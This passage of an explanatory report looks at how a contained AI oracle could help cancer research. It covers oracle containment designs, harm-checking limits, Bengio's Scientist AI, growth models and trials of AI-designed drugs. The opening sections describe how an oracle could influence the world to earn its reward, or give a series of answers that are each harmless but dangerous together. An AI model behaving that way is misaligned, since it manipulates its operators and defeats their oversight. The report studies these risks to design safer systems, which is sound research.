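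The operators should therefore break the question into parts that they can check separately. The cancer facility could divide its 1,024 candidates into 32 groups of 32 and ask for the best molecule in each group, so that each answer takes five bits. After each answer, the laboratory would measure the chosen molecule and another picked at random, and reward the oracle according to the difference. It would then compare the 32 winners itself. This would take 64 measurements instead of 1,024, but the laboratory could not be certain that it had found the best molecule.

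Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest the same comparison with a random choice for deciding which research project to fund. They also require the reward to be episodic, so the oracle maximizes only its reward for the current answer. An oracle that took later rewards into account might give a series of answers that were each harmless but dangerous together.

Since people always read the answers, the operators should avoid questions where naming an answer makes it correct. Armstrong and O'Rourke call a question "top answer preserving" if the best answer stays the same whether or not the oracle answers. "Which molecule binds best?" meets this test. "Which trial will attract the most volunteers?" may not, because patients might volunteer for whichever trial the oracle names.

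A short list of allowed answers stops the oracle from adding instructions of its own, but it does not limit how much depends on the answer. A government could decide whether to release a new organism based on a one-bit answer. The operators therefore still have to decide which questions are safe to ask.

### Why long designs are out of reach

Neither design can safely deliver the most ambitious products that supporters hope for, such as a new protein or the plans for a factory. The low-bandwidth oracle can only choose from answers that people have already listed. The counterfactual oracle's answers can be any length, but someone has to score them without letting them affect the world.

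A forecast of a drug's effect is easy to score in this way, because doctors can test the drug without seeing the forecast. Scoring a new drug design requires making the drug, which people can't do while the design is hidden from them. A robotic laboratory could make it without anyone reading the design, but the answer would then affect the world through the robots, and the oracle could earn a reward by influencing the result.

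Armstrong later offered prizes for the best questions to ask an oracle. According to *Results of $1,000 Oracle contest*, the best suggestions for the counterfactual oracle sped up difficult human work by asking it what people would have achieved if they had done the work themselves. The cancer facility might ask what its chemists would write after a year of work on a new drug. In the 2 per cent of cases where the answer stayed hidden, the chemists would spend the year and the scorer would compare their report with the oracle's. With 1,000 such questions, the facility would pay for about 20 years of research and could read about 980 of the oracle's reports.

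This could speed up research considerably, but an accurate oracle would report what the chemists would have found, including their mistakes. Its report would not include a cure that no team could have discovered in a year. Scoring is also difficult, because two good reports on the same problem may share few sentences.

The staff can also build a long design from short answers. For a protein of 100 amino acids, they can ask which single change would improve it most. There are 100 positions and 19 possible replacements at each, so the answer takes about 11 bits, and the laboratory can test the new protein before asking for another change. This works only if each change produces an improvement that the laboratory can measure. After 40 rounds, the oracle would have supplied about as many bits as a protein designed from scratch would need. The protection then depends on the tests between rounds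 and on the oracle optimizing only for the current round.

Mathematical proofs are an exception, because a checker can examine a long proof without anyone acting on it. Sarma and Hay (2017), in *Robust Computer Algebra, Theorem Proving, and Oracle AI*, treat computer algebra programs, which solve equations and manipulate formulas, as primitive oracles for mathematics. They propose linking these programs to theorem provers, which accept a result only if every step follows from stated axioms. They also warn that a specialised oracle that is harmless by itself could have flaws that become dangerous within a more general AI. A verified proof can contribute to medicine or engineering, but most knowledge in those fields does not come from axioms.

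### What a program cannot decide about other programs

If an oracle's answer is too long for people to check, they might want another program to decide whether acting on it would be harmful. *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) proves that no program can decide this correctly for every program and input.

The proof uses the halting problem, the task of determining whether a given program will eventually stop or run forever. Alan Turing showed in the 1930s that no procedure can do this correctly in every case. For any program T, one could write a new program that first runs T in isolation and then, if T stops, does something harmful. The new program causes harm only if T stops, so a perfect harm checker could be used to determine whether T stops. That would solve the halting problem, which is impossible, so no perfect harm checker can exist.

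The words "every possible" are essential here. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), published the following month by Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), points out that no procedure can prove or disprove every mathematical statement either, yet people can still prove Pythagoras' theorem. Engineers likewise verify particular programs, especially ones they designed to be easy to verify.

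Alfonseca and colleagues anticipate part of this reply. They assume that a superintelligence could run any program, and that the methods for verifying restricted programs would not work for a system powerful enough to help with epidemics or poverty. CSER answers that developers could build even a very capable AI so that it does not run arbitrary programs, but adds that complex programs can still have consequences that nobody predicts in practice. Alfonseca and colleagues accept that approximate checks are possible, with an error rate that may be very small but is never zero.

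*Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) shows how to avoid the problem through the AI's design. If developers build an AI from parts that always finish running, they can pass each output through a "judge" program and replace any output it rejects with an approved one. The final output is guaranteed to pass the judge's check, but the hard part is writing the judge, as with the specifications for Tegmark's proofs. For the cancer facility, a judge that accepts only whole numbers from 1 to 1,000 takes a line or two of code, but nobody knows enough to write one that accepts only molecules that will not damage the heart after five years.

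The theorem is therefore weaker evidence against a guarded facility than its title suggests. If an oracle is limited to 1,024 answers, people can examine the list without analysing the AI, so its internal behaviour need not be predictable. They may still misjudge a drug because biology is uncertain, but Turing's result has no bearing on that uncertainty.

### An AI with no stake in its answers

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues want to remove the oracle's goals during training, so that operators would not have to contain an AI that already had them. Their proposed "Scientist AI", described in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025), would have a world model that generates theories to explain data, and an inference machine that uses those theories to answer questions with probabilities. They expect it to help scientists in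 fields such as healthcare, to check the actions of AI agents, and to support safer research on more powerful AI. To prevent self-fulfilling forecasts, it could answer as though it did not exist or had no effect on the world, much like the counterfactual oracle.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, July 2026) presents a more formal version. The system is meant to learn from human writing without adopting the writers' aims. If a paper claims that a compound cures cancer in mice, the training data would record that its authors made the claim on a certain date. The system would then estimate separately whether the claim is true. Its training would also never reward it for what happens after people use its answers, a condition called consequence invariance.

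Bengio and colleagues then give an upper limit on the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor. The limit is the product of two numbers. One is the largest share of dangerous predictors at any given level of training error, before training favours some over others. The other is the most that training could multiply this share by accident. As an illustration, if the share were one in a billion and training could multiply it by 1,000, the chance would be at most one in a million. They argue that both numbers should be small, because serious harm would require many coordinated false answers and nothing in the training rewards such coordination. They have not measured either number in a working system.

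The proof covers harm from goals hidden in the predictor, but not misuse, honest mistakes, or agents that other developers build on top of the predictor. The design also includes a guardrail that estimates the harm from releasing an answer and withholds it if the risk is too high. In the mirror-life case, the guardrail might have flagged the danger that a committee of cancer specialists forgot to ask about. But it can recognise a danger only if its data contain enough information about that danger, and Bengio and colleagues leave open whether the data would.

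The formal version also allows the system to forecast the effects of its own answers. If several forecasts would come true once people read them, separate code would choose between them by rules that people can inspect. Heitzig proposes replacing this step with his ranges, so that no choice is needed.

So far, the project has produced more theory than working software. Bengio and colleagues specify what converting human writing into recorded claims must achieve, but do not give a complete algorithm for it. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), a statement from the nonprofit developing the system, proposes the experiments needed to test the safety argument. Later in July, LawZero (2026) announced that the chip maker Nvidia had donated computing resources for training and evaluating core components at scale. LawZero has also published experiments on existing language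 models, including one showing that models with 8 to 32 billion parameters can detect when researchers disturb their internal activity. These results are relevant to AI safety, but they do not show that a Scientist AI would be honest or could find a drug.

### When friends and enemies read the same advice

Even a perfectly honest oracle cannot always help one group without helping its enemies. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* models this problem mathematically, using games in which an attacker gains exactly what a defender loses. For example, a customs service chooses which ports to inspect while a smuggler chooses which port to use. Both know the rules, but only the oracle can calculate the best strategy, and both read its advice.

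The main theorem applies when the smuggler can calculate at least as well as the customs service. If the advice always lets the service work out its best strategy, it also lets the smuggler work out his, because knowing one side's best strategy makes the other side's much easier to calculate. An oracle that does not know who is reading therefore cannot fully help the defender without also helping the attacker. The advice may still do more good than harm, because the customs service can guarantee itself a minimum result by following its best strategy, however well the smuggler plays.

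Revealing only part of the answer can help the defender more than revealing all of it. One example in the paper has four equally likely situations, two in which full information helps the defender and two in which it helps the attacker. The defender wins half the time on average if the oracle reveals all four, but three-quarters of the time if it reveals only the two that help the defender. This supports letting a facility's operators withhold some answers, although calculating which ones can be extremely difficult.

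Silence can also reveal information. In another example, a defender may be strong or weak, and a helpful oracle announces when the defender is strong. An attacker who hears no announcement concludes that the defender is weak and launches a major attack. The defender's average result falls from 2 without the oracle to −3.5 with it. A facility known for publishing good news about its country's defences could cause the same problem whenever it published nothing.

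The theorem has little bearing on most medical answers, such as a treatment for pancreatic cancer, because they involve no attacker. It applies to dual-use questions, such as how to detect or stop a dangerous infection. A guarded facility could avoid the theorem's conditions by giving those answers only to people it had vetted, but this is harder once thousands of hospitals need the answer. According to the paper, an oracle also probably could not remain the only one of its kind, since building one would show others that it was possible.

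## Economic models of an AI that advises but does not act

Even if the oracle were honest, its answers were safe, and everyone who could use them did, people would still have to build the factories, run the trials and nurse the patients. Most economic models of AI describe either an assistant to workers or a full replacement for them, and few deal with an AI that only supplies ideas. But parts of those models can be combined to estimate how much growth would remain with such an AI.

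### How research turns into growth

In standard growth theory, living standards rise in the long run because people find better ways of doing things. Any number of people can use an idea at once, whereas only the workshop that has a lathe can use it. More researchers find more ideas, but each new idea tends to be harder to find than the last. *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth*, from the American policy group EIG, reports that the share of inventors in the US workforce more than quadrupled between 1980 and 2020, yet productivity growth lagged.

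Restrepo (2025), in *We Wont be Missed*, uses an equation for this that, slightly simplified, reads

growth rate of technology = R / Z^β

where R is research effort, Z is the level of technology and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Figures that Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, take from earlier research imply a β of 3. Doubling the level of technology then makes the same research effort only an eighth as effective at raising the growth rate.

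Suppose human research effort rises by 3 per cent a year, which is what it takes to keep technology and productivity growing at 1 per cent. An oracle then suddenly multiplies the world's research effort by ten, while human effort keeps rising at the same rate. Growth jumps to 10 per cent. But the easier ideas soon run out, and after ten years growth is down to about 3 per cent and heading back towards 1. Productivity ends up a little more than twice as high as it would have been without the oracle. To sustain 10 per cent growth, research effort would have to keep rising by 30 per cent every year.

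Productivity would still grow by about 5 per cent a year on average over the first decade, which supports the hopeful case because it is close to the threshold of growth several times faster than today's. This result depends on whether an AI that only answers questions could multiply research effort by ten.

### RAND's Tool World and Agent World

Sytsma (2025), in *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential*, a report for the American research organisation RAND, compares two imaginary economies between 2025 and 2045. In "Tool World", AI only assists people. In "Agent World", it can replace them. Output in both follows the same formula:

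Y = K^0.35 × (A × L)^0.65

K is the stock of machines and buildings, A is the level of technology and L is labour. In Tool World, L includes only people, so it grows no faster than the population. AI contributes by helping researchers, each of whom then does the work of 1.1 to 1.9 unaided researchers.

In Agent World, AI agents count as labour too, and each does the work of one to ten people. Agents also do research on their own, each matching one to 20 human researchers. Companies get more agents by buying more computing equipment, and starting sometime between 2026 and 2030, the number of agents can grow faster than the equipment. Labour can therefore expand about as fast as companies can pay for it.

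Nobody knows the right values for most of these quantities, so Sytsma ran 1,000 simulations with values drawn from wide ranges. The economy grows by 1.8 per cent a year without AI, by an average of 2.0 per cent in Tool World and by an average of 5.8 per cent in Agent World. The gap between the two worlds has a mean of 3.8 percentage points and a median of 2.6. In about 2 per cent of the simulations, Tool World grows faster by about 0.1 points, because the agents in those runs are inefficient and short of computing power.

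The report gives inconsistent figures for how much larger Agent World's economy is than Tool World's by 2045. The results give an average of 3.55 times, but other passages say 3.6, "three times" and "nearly four times". More importantly, all these figures overstate the typical result. Median growth is 4.6 per cent in Agent World and 2.0 per cent in Tool World, which over twenty years makes Agent World's economy only about 1.65 times as large. The average is much higher because Agent World's economy ends up hundreds of times larger, or more, in a few simulations. At the median growth rates, a country that kept to tools would give up about 40 per cent of its possible output in 2045, rather than the roughly 70 per cent implied by the average.

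The gap depends most on how many agents a given amount of computing power can run. Sytsma's range for that number spans a factor of 1,000, and he calls it highly speculative.

He also assumes that in Agent World developers have already solved alignment and workers move to new jobs without unrest. He intends the results as an upper bound on what agents could add, so they cannot show that agents are the better choice. Sytsma calculates that, to make up for the output lost up to 2045, Tool World's other advantages, such as safety, would have to be worth between 1.2 and 2.8 times a year's GDP, depending on how much a planner dislikes risk. He regards this as a fairly low bar if the alternative carries a real chance of catastrophe.

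### Why an oracle fits neither world

The AI in the cancer facility fits neither Tool World nor Agent World. It is too capable for Tool World, where AI never adds more than the equivalent of 0.9 researchers for each human researcher. An oracle that could find what every cancer researcher had missed might add far more. It doesn't fit Agent World because it cannot pour concrete, drive a lorry or take a blood sample.

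The nearest match would combine Agent World's research with Tool World's labour, which Sytsma did not simulate. He did find that growth takes off when agents make up more than 90 per cent of researchers, and that economies where they make up less than a quarter gain little. These results do not show what an AI that only does research would achieve, because the economies with the most AI researchers also have a great many AI workers.

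Restrepo comes closer, with a model of an economy in which computers can eventually do every kind of work. He calculates the long-run growth rate for three ways of using a supply of computing power that grows at a steady rate g:

- if all of it goes to production, the economy grows at g;
- if all of it goes to science, the economy grows at g/β;
- if it goes to both, the economy grows at g + g/β.

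For example, if computing power grows by 15 per cent a year and β is 3, production alone gives growth of 15 per cent, science alone gives 5 per cent, and the two together give 20 per cent. The 5 per cent figure is closest to an oracle's economy, since people there still do all the productive work. At that rate, output would double every 14 years. If β were only 0.5, science alone would give growth of 30 per cent, twice the rate from production alone.

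Even the 5 per cent is too high for an oracle. Restrepo assumes that computers can control whatever hardware a task needs, so his automated science includes the laboratory work, which an oracle would leave to people.

Containment would also affect who gains from AI. In Restrepo's model, once computers can do all essential work, wages stop rising and labour's share of income falls towards zero, although workers as a group still earn more than they did before AI. If people still had to do some essential work, their labour would stay scarce and their pay would rise as technology improved.

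### When thinking is unlimited but physical work is not

A bottleneck is a step that limits the whole process no matter how fast the other steps become. Suppose each research project takes six months of thinking followed by six months of laboratory work. If an oracle does the thinking instantly, a team can finish two projects a year instead of one, but a cleverer oracle would not help it finish a third because the laboratory work would still take six months per project.

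The general version of this example has two equally weighted tasks, thinking (x₁) and physical work (x₂):

output = 1 / (0.5/x₁ + 0.5/x₂)

If both inputs start at 1, output is 1. Ten times as much thinking raises output to 1.82, a hundred times as much raises it to 1.98, and unlimited thinking raises it to 2.

The result depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily one task can substitute for the other and is 0.5 in the formula above. A low value means that extra thinking is nearly useless without more physical work. Unlimited thinking multiplies output by at most 2^(σ/(1−σ)) when σ is below 1, but can raise output without limit when σ is 1 or above.

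| Elasticity of substitution (σ) | Output with 10 times the thinking | With 100 times | With unlimited thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.34 | 1.35 | 1.35 |
| 0.5 | 1.82 | 1.98 | 2 |
| 0.75 | 2.55 | 4.46 | 8 |
| 1 | 3.16 | 10 | no limit |
| Perfect substitutes | 5.5 | 50.5 | no limit |

In a laboratory, thinking substitutes for physical work when a good prediction makes a measurement unnecessary. An oracle that reliably picked the best of 1,000 molecules would save chemists hundreds of measurements, so σ may be quite high at that stage. It is probably much lower in the later stages of drug development, because even a very good prediction does not shorten a trial that follows patients for five years.

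The same table helps to answer the earlier question about multiplying research effort by ten. If research is half thinking and half experiment and σ is 0.5, an oracle that supplies unlimited thinking only doubles the effort. With β at 3, technology is eventually 26 per cent more advanced than it would have been. If σ is 0.75, effort rises eightfold and technology eventually doubles relative to that baseline. A tenfold rise in effort needs a σ of about 0.77, even with unlimited thinking. Fairly small differences in σ therefore separate a modest gain from a very large one, and nobody has measured σ for research done with an oracle.

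The calculation is too pessimistic in holding physical work at 1 forever. The staff could ask the oracle for designs for faster instruments or better laboratory robots. If these doubled the physical work that people could do, output would double again, to 4 in the case where σ is 0.5. People would have to build and install the new equipment first, but much of past growth came about this way.

### Weak links in the whole economy

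An economy contains far more than two tasks, and economists call those that hold back the others "weak links". Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones examined them in a 2019 chapter that treats AI as a continuation of earlier automation. As Jones and Tonetti summarise it, bottlenecks may limit the effect of AI on growth, but explosive growth is possible if AI fully automates both the production of goods and the search for ideas. An oracle, which only gives advice, could automate at most the search for ideas.

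Charles Jones and his Stanford colleague Christopher Tonetti have since quantified the argument. Software accounts for about 2 per cent of the US economy. If machines did all of that work with infinite productivity, and σ were 0.5, GDP would rise by about 2 per cent. They then suppose that machines do all cognitive work, meaning anything a person could do remotely on a computer, which they take to be a third of the economy. With σ at 0.3, the value they prefer, output rises by less than 20 per cent. It rises by 50 per cent if σ is 0.5 and more than triples if σ is 0.75. These are one-time increases in the level of output, and they exclude any gains from new ideas that would make the remaining work more productive.

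Their full model does allow for new ideas, and it lets automation spread from task to task. If machines across the economy keep improving at their historical pace, growth rises only to about 2.5 per cent by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13 per cent higher than they would be at a constant growth rate. If all machines start improving as fast as those in the computer industry, growth passes 6 per cent by 2030 and approaches 10 per cent by 2040. Income would then become infinite before 2060, unless some essential tasks always needed people. (No economy can have infinite income, so the last result really means that the model stops being informative at about that point.)

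Only the second case would transform the economy, if that means growth several times faster than today's. Jones and Tonetti regard the two cases as extremes. They also call the draft preliminary, and part of the evidence is weak. To estimate how many tasks firms had automated in each year, they asked ChatGPT to search for sources and make a judgment, a step they call "heroic". If firms had automated only half as fast as estimated, the minimum by which machines have outpaced people across private business would drop from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1.

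Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) accepts the idea of weak links but expects them to disappear sooner. It predicts growth of at least 30 per cent by 2040 because it expects automation to happen earlier than Charles Jones is willing to imagine. Coey's *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) attributes most of the disagreement between economists and AI companies to how seriously each takes bottlenecks. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) finds Jones's latest essay persuasive on the medium term, when Jones expects AI to add only modestly to growth even though he accepts that its abilities will keep improving very quickly.

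Weak links may also speed up the risks of AI while they slow its benefits, as Charles Jones (2026) points out in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, because an attacker only has to break one link, while faster growth requires machines to take over the vast majority of them. His example is a criminal who uses an AI to hack the financial system or a virology laboratory. The same applies to the facility's answers. A better battery design may take years to put into use because it requires mines, factories and permits, while one person with modest equipment might be able to use a dangerous answer.

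### Research or broad automation

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, disagrees with the heads of several AI companies, who expect most of AI's benefit to come from research. Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* cites Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who has said that AI could cure all diseases and "solve energy", and Sam Altman, who expects AI's effect on science to surpass everything else. If the company heads are right, a contained oracle would miss relatively little of the benefit.

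Epoch AI first argues from past growth that an AI able to do any job would create far more value outside the laboratory than inside it. Between 1988 and 2022, American output per hour of work rose by about 1.9 per cent a year. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics attributes about 0.2 points of this to private research, and Epoch AI estimates that public research added roughly as much again, which brings the total for research to about a fifth of the growth. Roughly half of the growth came from giving workers more equipment, and the rest came from factors such as better management and learning on the job. The United States also spends about 20 times as much on labour in general as on labour for research.

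This way of dividing up growth probably understates research's contribution. Companies buy more equipment partly because new ideas make it worth buying, and without new ideas each extra machine would add less than the one before. If research is also credited with the investment it makes worthwhile, its share of growth rises from about a fifth to about a third with Sytsma's figure of 0.35 for the role of capital, which is still less than half.

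Past shares also cannot show what would happen if research suddenly became much cheaper. Epoch AI accepts that a technology able to automate research completely, and used for nothing else, would probably add at least a few percentage points to annual growth. If research now contributes 0.4 points, as Epoch estimates, ten times the research effort would at first contribute 4 points, a gain of 3.6. But if laboratory work limited the increase to a doubling, as in the case where σ is 0.5, the gain would be only 0.4 points. An oracle's effect on growth could fall anywhere in that range or outside it, and would fade as ideas got harder to find.

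Epoch AI's second argument supports the lower figure. Epoch AI reviewed a list of 14 tasks that medical scientists perform and judged that only six require abstract reasoning alone. Of the five most important tasks, only one did. The others included handling toxic materials and preparing tissue samples. These are Epoch AI's own judgments, and a count of tasks does not measure how long each one takes. Still, six out of 14 is close to the even split in the two-task example. Epoch AI adds that researchers have already automated much of their programming and physical work without dramatically accelerating science.

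*Will explosive growth stem primarily from AI R&D*, a response on the EA Forum to Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, calls their claim "big-if-true" because so many forecasts begin with automated research.

In *AI in Research & Development*, a talk published by the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, Benjamin Jones says that AI's influence on research is arguably its most important economic effect, because research can change the rate of growth itself. However, Jones and Tonetti note that a 2025 paper by Benjamin Jones suggests bottlenecks may limit growth even when AI automates research and development.

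The two sides also disagree less than they seem to, because broad automation requires someone to invent the machines. Jones and Tonetti estimate that if American businesses had stopped automating new tasks in 1950, they would have lost 87 per cent of the productivity growth that followed. An oracle could contribute to this kind of growth by designing machines that pick fruit or lay bricks, but the growth would come only as fast as people built them.

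### Which forecasts an oracle's supporters can use

Forecasts of very fast growth mostly depend on AI taking over ordinary work. In Sytsma's model, agents are perfect substitutes for human workers, and he accepts that growth would probably be much lower if agents and humans needed each other to do the work. Epoch AI thinks growth could reach ten times today's rate or more, but it expects that growth to come from AI working across the economy, which containment rules out. People who expect explosive growth from AI in general may therefore expect little from an oracle, and its supporters cannot cite those forecasts without first subtracting the growth that comes from AI workers.

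Forecasts of growth from research alone depend on σ, which measures how easily one input can replace another, and β, which measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Growth of 5 per cent or more for a decade is a reasonable forecast if good predictions can replace most experiments and many discoveries are within easy reach. If most experiments are unavoidable and ideas get harder to find as quickly as they have in the past, research would add only about half a point to growth at first. The lower forecast has more evidence behind it, because σ appears to be below 1 in the parts of the economy where economists have estimated it. Epoch AI cites an estimate of 0.7 for labour and equipment in American manufacturing, though this may not apply to laboratory research with an oracle, which nobody has yet been able to test.

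GDP is also a poor measure of what the cancer facility is meant to achieve. If a cheap pill cured pancreatic cancer, patients would gain years of life that hardly appear in the national accounts, and GDP might fall slightly at first as hospitals stopped charging for long courses of treatment. A contained oracle could therefore transform medicine while adding only a few tenths of a percentage point to GDP growth.

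## What the record of AI-designed drugs says about curing cancer

The cancer facility is hypothetical, but doctors have been giving AI-designed molecules to patients for several years. The results are the best available evidence of how much a good answer from an AI can achieve when people have to do the rest of the work.

### Why there is no single cure to ask for

Cancer is more than 200 diseases, as Transformer's *Why AI won't cure cancer anytime soon* points out, and they affect different combinations of cells and organs. Doctors keep dividing these diseases further, and now group lung cancers, for example, by the genetic alteration in the tumour. Targeted drugs exist for about half of lung cancer patients, according to the economics paper *On the Economic Infeasibility of Personalized Medicine, and a Solution*, but some of the alterations occur in fewer than 1 per cent of patients.

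Even within a single tumour, cells differ, so a drug may kill most of them but leave a few resistant ones that then multiply. Emilia Javorsky, a physician at the Future of Life Institute, says in the Center for Humane Technology's *Why superintelligence won't cure cancer* that the more scientists learn about cancer, the more complex and individual it turns out to be.

If the facility's staff asked their oracle to "cure cancer", they could expect a research programme at best. A stringent prompt has to name something like one protein in one kind of tumour, so they would need to ask a great many such questions and test each answer separately.

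AI has already solved one narrow problem in biology extremely well, predicting the shapes of proteins. In July 2021 Google DeepMind released its AlphaFold system's predictions for every protein in the human body. Transformer attributes this success to unusually good conditions, in which the developers had a huge, clean database of known shapes and knew what form the answer should take, and biologists already had ways to check it. No such database exists for cancer, and even perfect knowledge of protein shapes would not explain why a tumour spreads.

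### How a drug gets from an idea to a patient

Drug development usually begins with a target, a molecule in the body (most often a protein) that helps to cause the disease. Chemists look for a compound that acts on the target, then improve it by repeatedly designing, making and testing new versions. They want it to bind tightly, reach the tumour, last long enough in the body and spare healthy organs, but improving one of these properties often worsens another. Researchers then test the best candidates in animals. These steps take about four years on average, according to the Financial Times' interview with the head of the Swiss drug company Novartis, *Novartis rejects AI industry hopes to cure cancer* (2026). Flash.gr's *Η Novartis καταρρίπτει την αισιοδοξία της Anthropic* relays the interview in Greek.

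Trials in people follow. In phase 1, doctors give the drug to a few dozen people to find a safe dose. In phase 2, they give it to patients with the disease to see whether it seems to work and at what dose. Phase 3 compares it with a placebo or the standard treatment, often in hundreds or thousands of patients. The company then sends the results to a regulator, such as the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether to approve the drug.

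The table's figures for the last four stages come from *Clinical Development Success Rates and Contributing Factors 2011–2020* (2021), a study of more than 9,000 drug programmes by the Biotechnology Innovation Organization, an American industry group.

| Stage | Average time | Share that goes on | What an AI's answer could replace | What people still have to do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target, molecule and animal tests | 4 years | varies widely | Much of the search for a target and a molecule | Make the molecule and test it in cells and animals |
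| Phase 1 | 2.3 years | 52% | Some of the work of choosing doses | Give it to volunteers and watch them |
| Phase 2 | 3.6 years | 29% | Some of the work of choosing suitable patients | Treat patients and measure the effect |
| Phase 3 | 3.3 years | 58% | Some of the work of designing the trial | Recruit many patients and follow them |
| Review | 1.3 years | 91% | Drafting the application | Judge the evidence and decide |

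Multiplying the four percentages gives about an 8 per cent chance that a drug entering phase 1 will be approved. Cancer drugs did worse, at about 5 per cent, so companies tested about 19 for each approval. The four stages add up to 10.5 years, but Novartis's average of 12 years for the whole process leaves only eight for trials and review. Such averages depend on which drugs are included. Technology Magazine (2026) gives 10 to 15 years from first research to approval, a range that includes both 10.5 and 12.

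A contained AI's time savings could therefore come mostly in the first row. But programmes are most likely to stop in phase 2, where about seven in ten do. Phase 2 is often the first real test of whether the drug's target matters in patients. A molecule can bind its protein perfectly and still not help patients if the chemists chose the wrong protein.

### Rentosertib, an AI-designed drug in 71 patients

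The best-documented case is rentosertib, a drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease in which scar tissue builds up in the lungs and breathing gets steadily harder. Its developer, Insilico Medicine, used AI to pick the target, an enzyme called TNIK, and to generate molecules that block it. *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* reports that going from finding the target to naming a candidate took roughly 18 months. A phase 1 trial then tested the drug in 78 healthy people.

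Xu, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *A generative AI-discovered TNIK inhibitor for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis*, reported the first results in patients. The trial was a small, early phase 2 (phase 2a), designed mainly to test safety. Doctors at 22 sites in China randomly assigned 71 patients to a placebo or to the drug at 30 mg once a day, 30 mg twice a day, or 60 mg once a day. Patients could stay on their usual medicines, and neither they nor their doctors knew which treatment each patient was getting.

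The doctors also measured how much air each patient could breathe out after a full breath. According to BiopharmaTrend's *AI-designed TNIK inhibitor shows lung function gains in IPF* (2025), after 12 weeks that amount had risen by an average of 98.4 millilitres in the group on 60 mg once a day and fallen by 20.3 millilitres in the placebo group.

A gap of nearly 119 millilitres is encouraging, because existing drugs generally only slow the decline. But each group had only about 18 patients. Xu and colleagues give 95 per cent confidence intervals of 10.9 to 185.9 millilitres for the high-dose group and −116.1 to 75.6 millilitres for the placebo group. The ranges overlap a good deal, so chance may account for much of the gap.

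AJMC's *AI-Derived Therapy for IPF Shows Potential in Phase 2a Trial* reports that side effects were about as common on placebo as on the drug. Patients who stopped treatment early usually did so because of liver toxicity or diarrhoea, according to Drug Discovery and Development. The data on patients' quality of life were "largely inconclusive", and the investigators asked for longer trials with more patients from more countries. The trial lasted twelve weeks, which is far too short to show whether the drug helps patients live longer.

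*A Scoping Review of Emerging Treatments in the Pipeline* lists a similar study of 60 patients in the United States. In August 2026 the business publication Inc. Russia reported that rentosertib had reached phase 3, but the report gave no results.

Rentosertib partly supports the hopeful case. The AI contributed a target and a molecule, and a contained AI could in principle have supplied both as answers. Chemists, doctors and volunteers spent years doing the rest in the ordinary way, and they still don't know whether the drug works.

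### Approvals and success rates so far

By August 2026, no drug that its makers labelled as AI-discovered had reached the market, according to Transformer. Some people call zasocitinib, a pill for the skin disease psoriasis, the first AI-designed drug to pass phase 3 trials, while others call it ordinary computational chemistry. Nimbus Therapeutics found the molecule with software from the company Schrödinger that relies heavily on simulating physics as well as on machine learning. In December 2025 the Japanese company Takeda announced that the drug had succeeded in two phase 3 trials and said it would apply for approval.

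AI has already helped to find a new use for an existing drug. In February 2020, the London company BenevolentAI used it to search existing medicines for one that might help against COVID-19, and proposed the arthritis pill baricitinib in *The Lancet*. The FDA authorised emergency use that November and gave full approval in 2022. A question about existing medicines is close to a stringent prompt, since people had already written the list of possible answers. Doctors also knew a lot about the pill's side effects, which saved years, though it still took trials in hospital patients to show that the pill worked.

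Machine learning played a part in a cancer vaccine that Moderna is developing, but Transformer calls it "a huge stretch" to credit AI with the vaccine, as some enthusiasts have. The first human trial began in September 2022, before the release of ChatGPT, and the laboratory work had started years earlier.

It is hard to tell from individual drugs whether AI improves the odds of success. Jayatunga, Ayers and colleagues (2024), in *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?*, counted the AI-discovered molecules that had finished each phase by the end of 2023. In phase 1, 21 of 24 had succeeded, or 88 per cent, compared with 52 per cent in the much larger industry count. In phase 2, four of ten had succeeded, or 40 per cent, compared with 29 per cent in the industry count.

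The phase 1 result is probably more than luck. With 24 molecules, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 68 to 97 per cent, which is above the industry figure. The result suggests that AI is good at designing molecules that people can tolerate, but AI companies may have chosen easier targets, and the two counts may use slightly different definitions of success. The phase 2 interval runs from about 12 to 74 per cent, so AI could have made the odds much better or much worse. An oracle would have to do better in phase 2 to transform medicine.

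### Whether better drugs need shorter trials

In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei expects AI to compress the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into five to ten. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind and the drug company Isomorphic, said in 2025 that AI might cure all diseases within about a decade.

Amodei knows that trials are slow, but he thinks much of the delay comes from testing drugs that barely work. A typical new cancer drug extends life by a few months, so companies need huge trials to tell the benefit from chance. He points out that everyone moves faster when something works very well, as when regulators cleared the COVID-19 vaccines in about nine months. Better science would therefore make trials shorter and more likely to succeed.

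The statistics support him up to a point. Suppose doctors split patients evenly between a new drug and the standard treatment, and want an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference in survival at the usual 5 per cent significance level. The number of deaths the trial has to record is roughly

deaths = 31.4 / (ln h)²

where h is the death rate on the new drug divided by the death rate on the standard one. A drug that cuts the death rate by a quarter (h = 0.75) needs about 380 deaths, while one that halves it (h = 0.5) needs only about 65.

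In advanced pancreatic cancer, about half of patients on standard treatment die within a year. If the drug halved the death rate, a trial of 130 patients would record its 65 deaths about 17 months after they all started treatment. The trial of the weaker drug would need about 29 months, even with 500 patients. A very effective drug from the facility could shorten the largest trial by a year and reduce the number of patients needed by hundreds.

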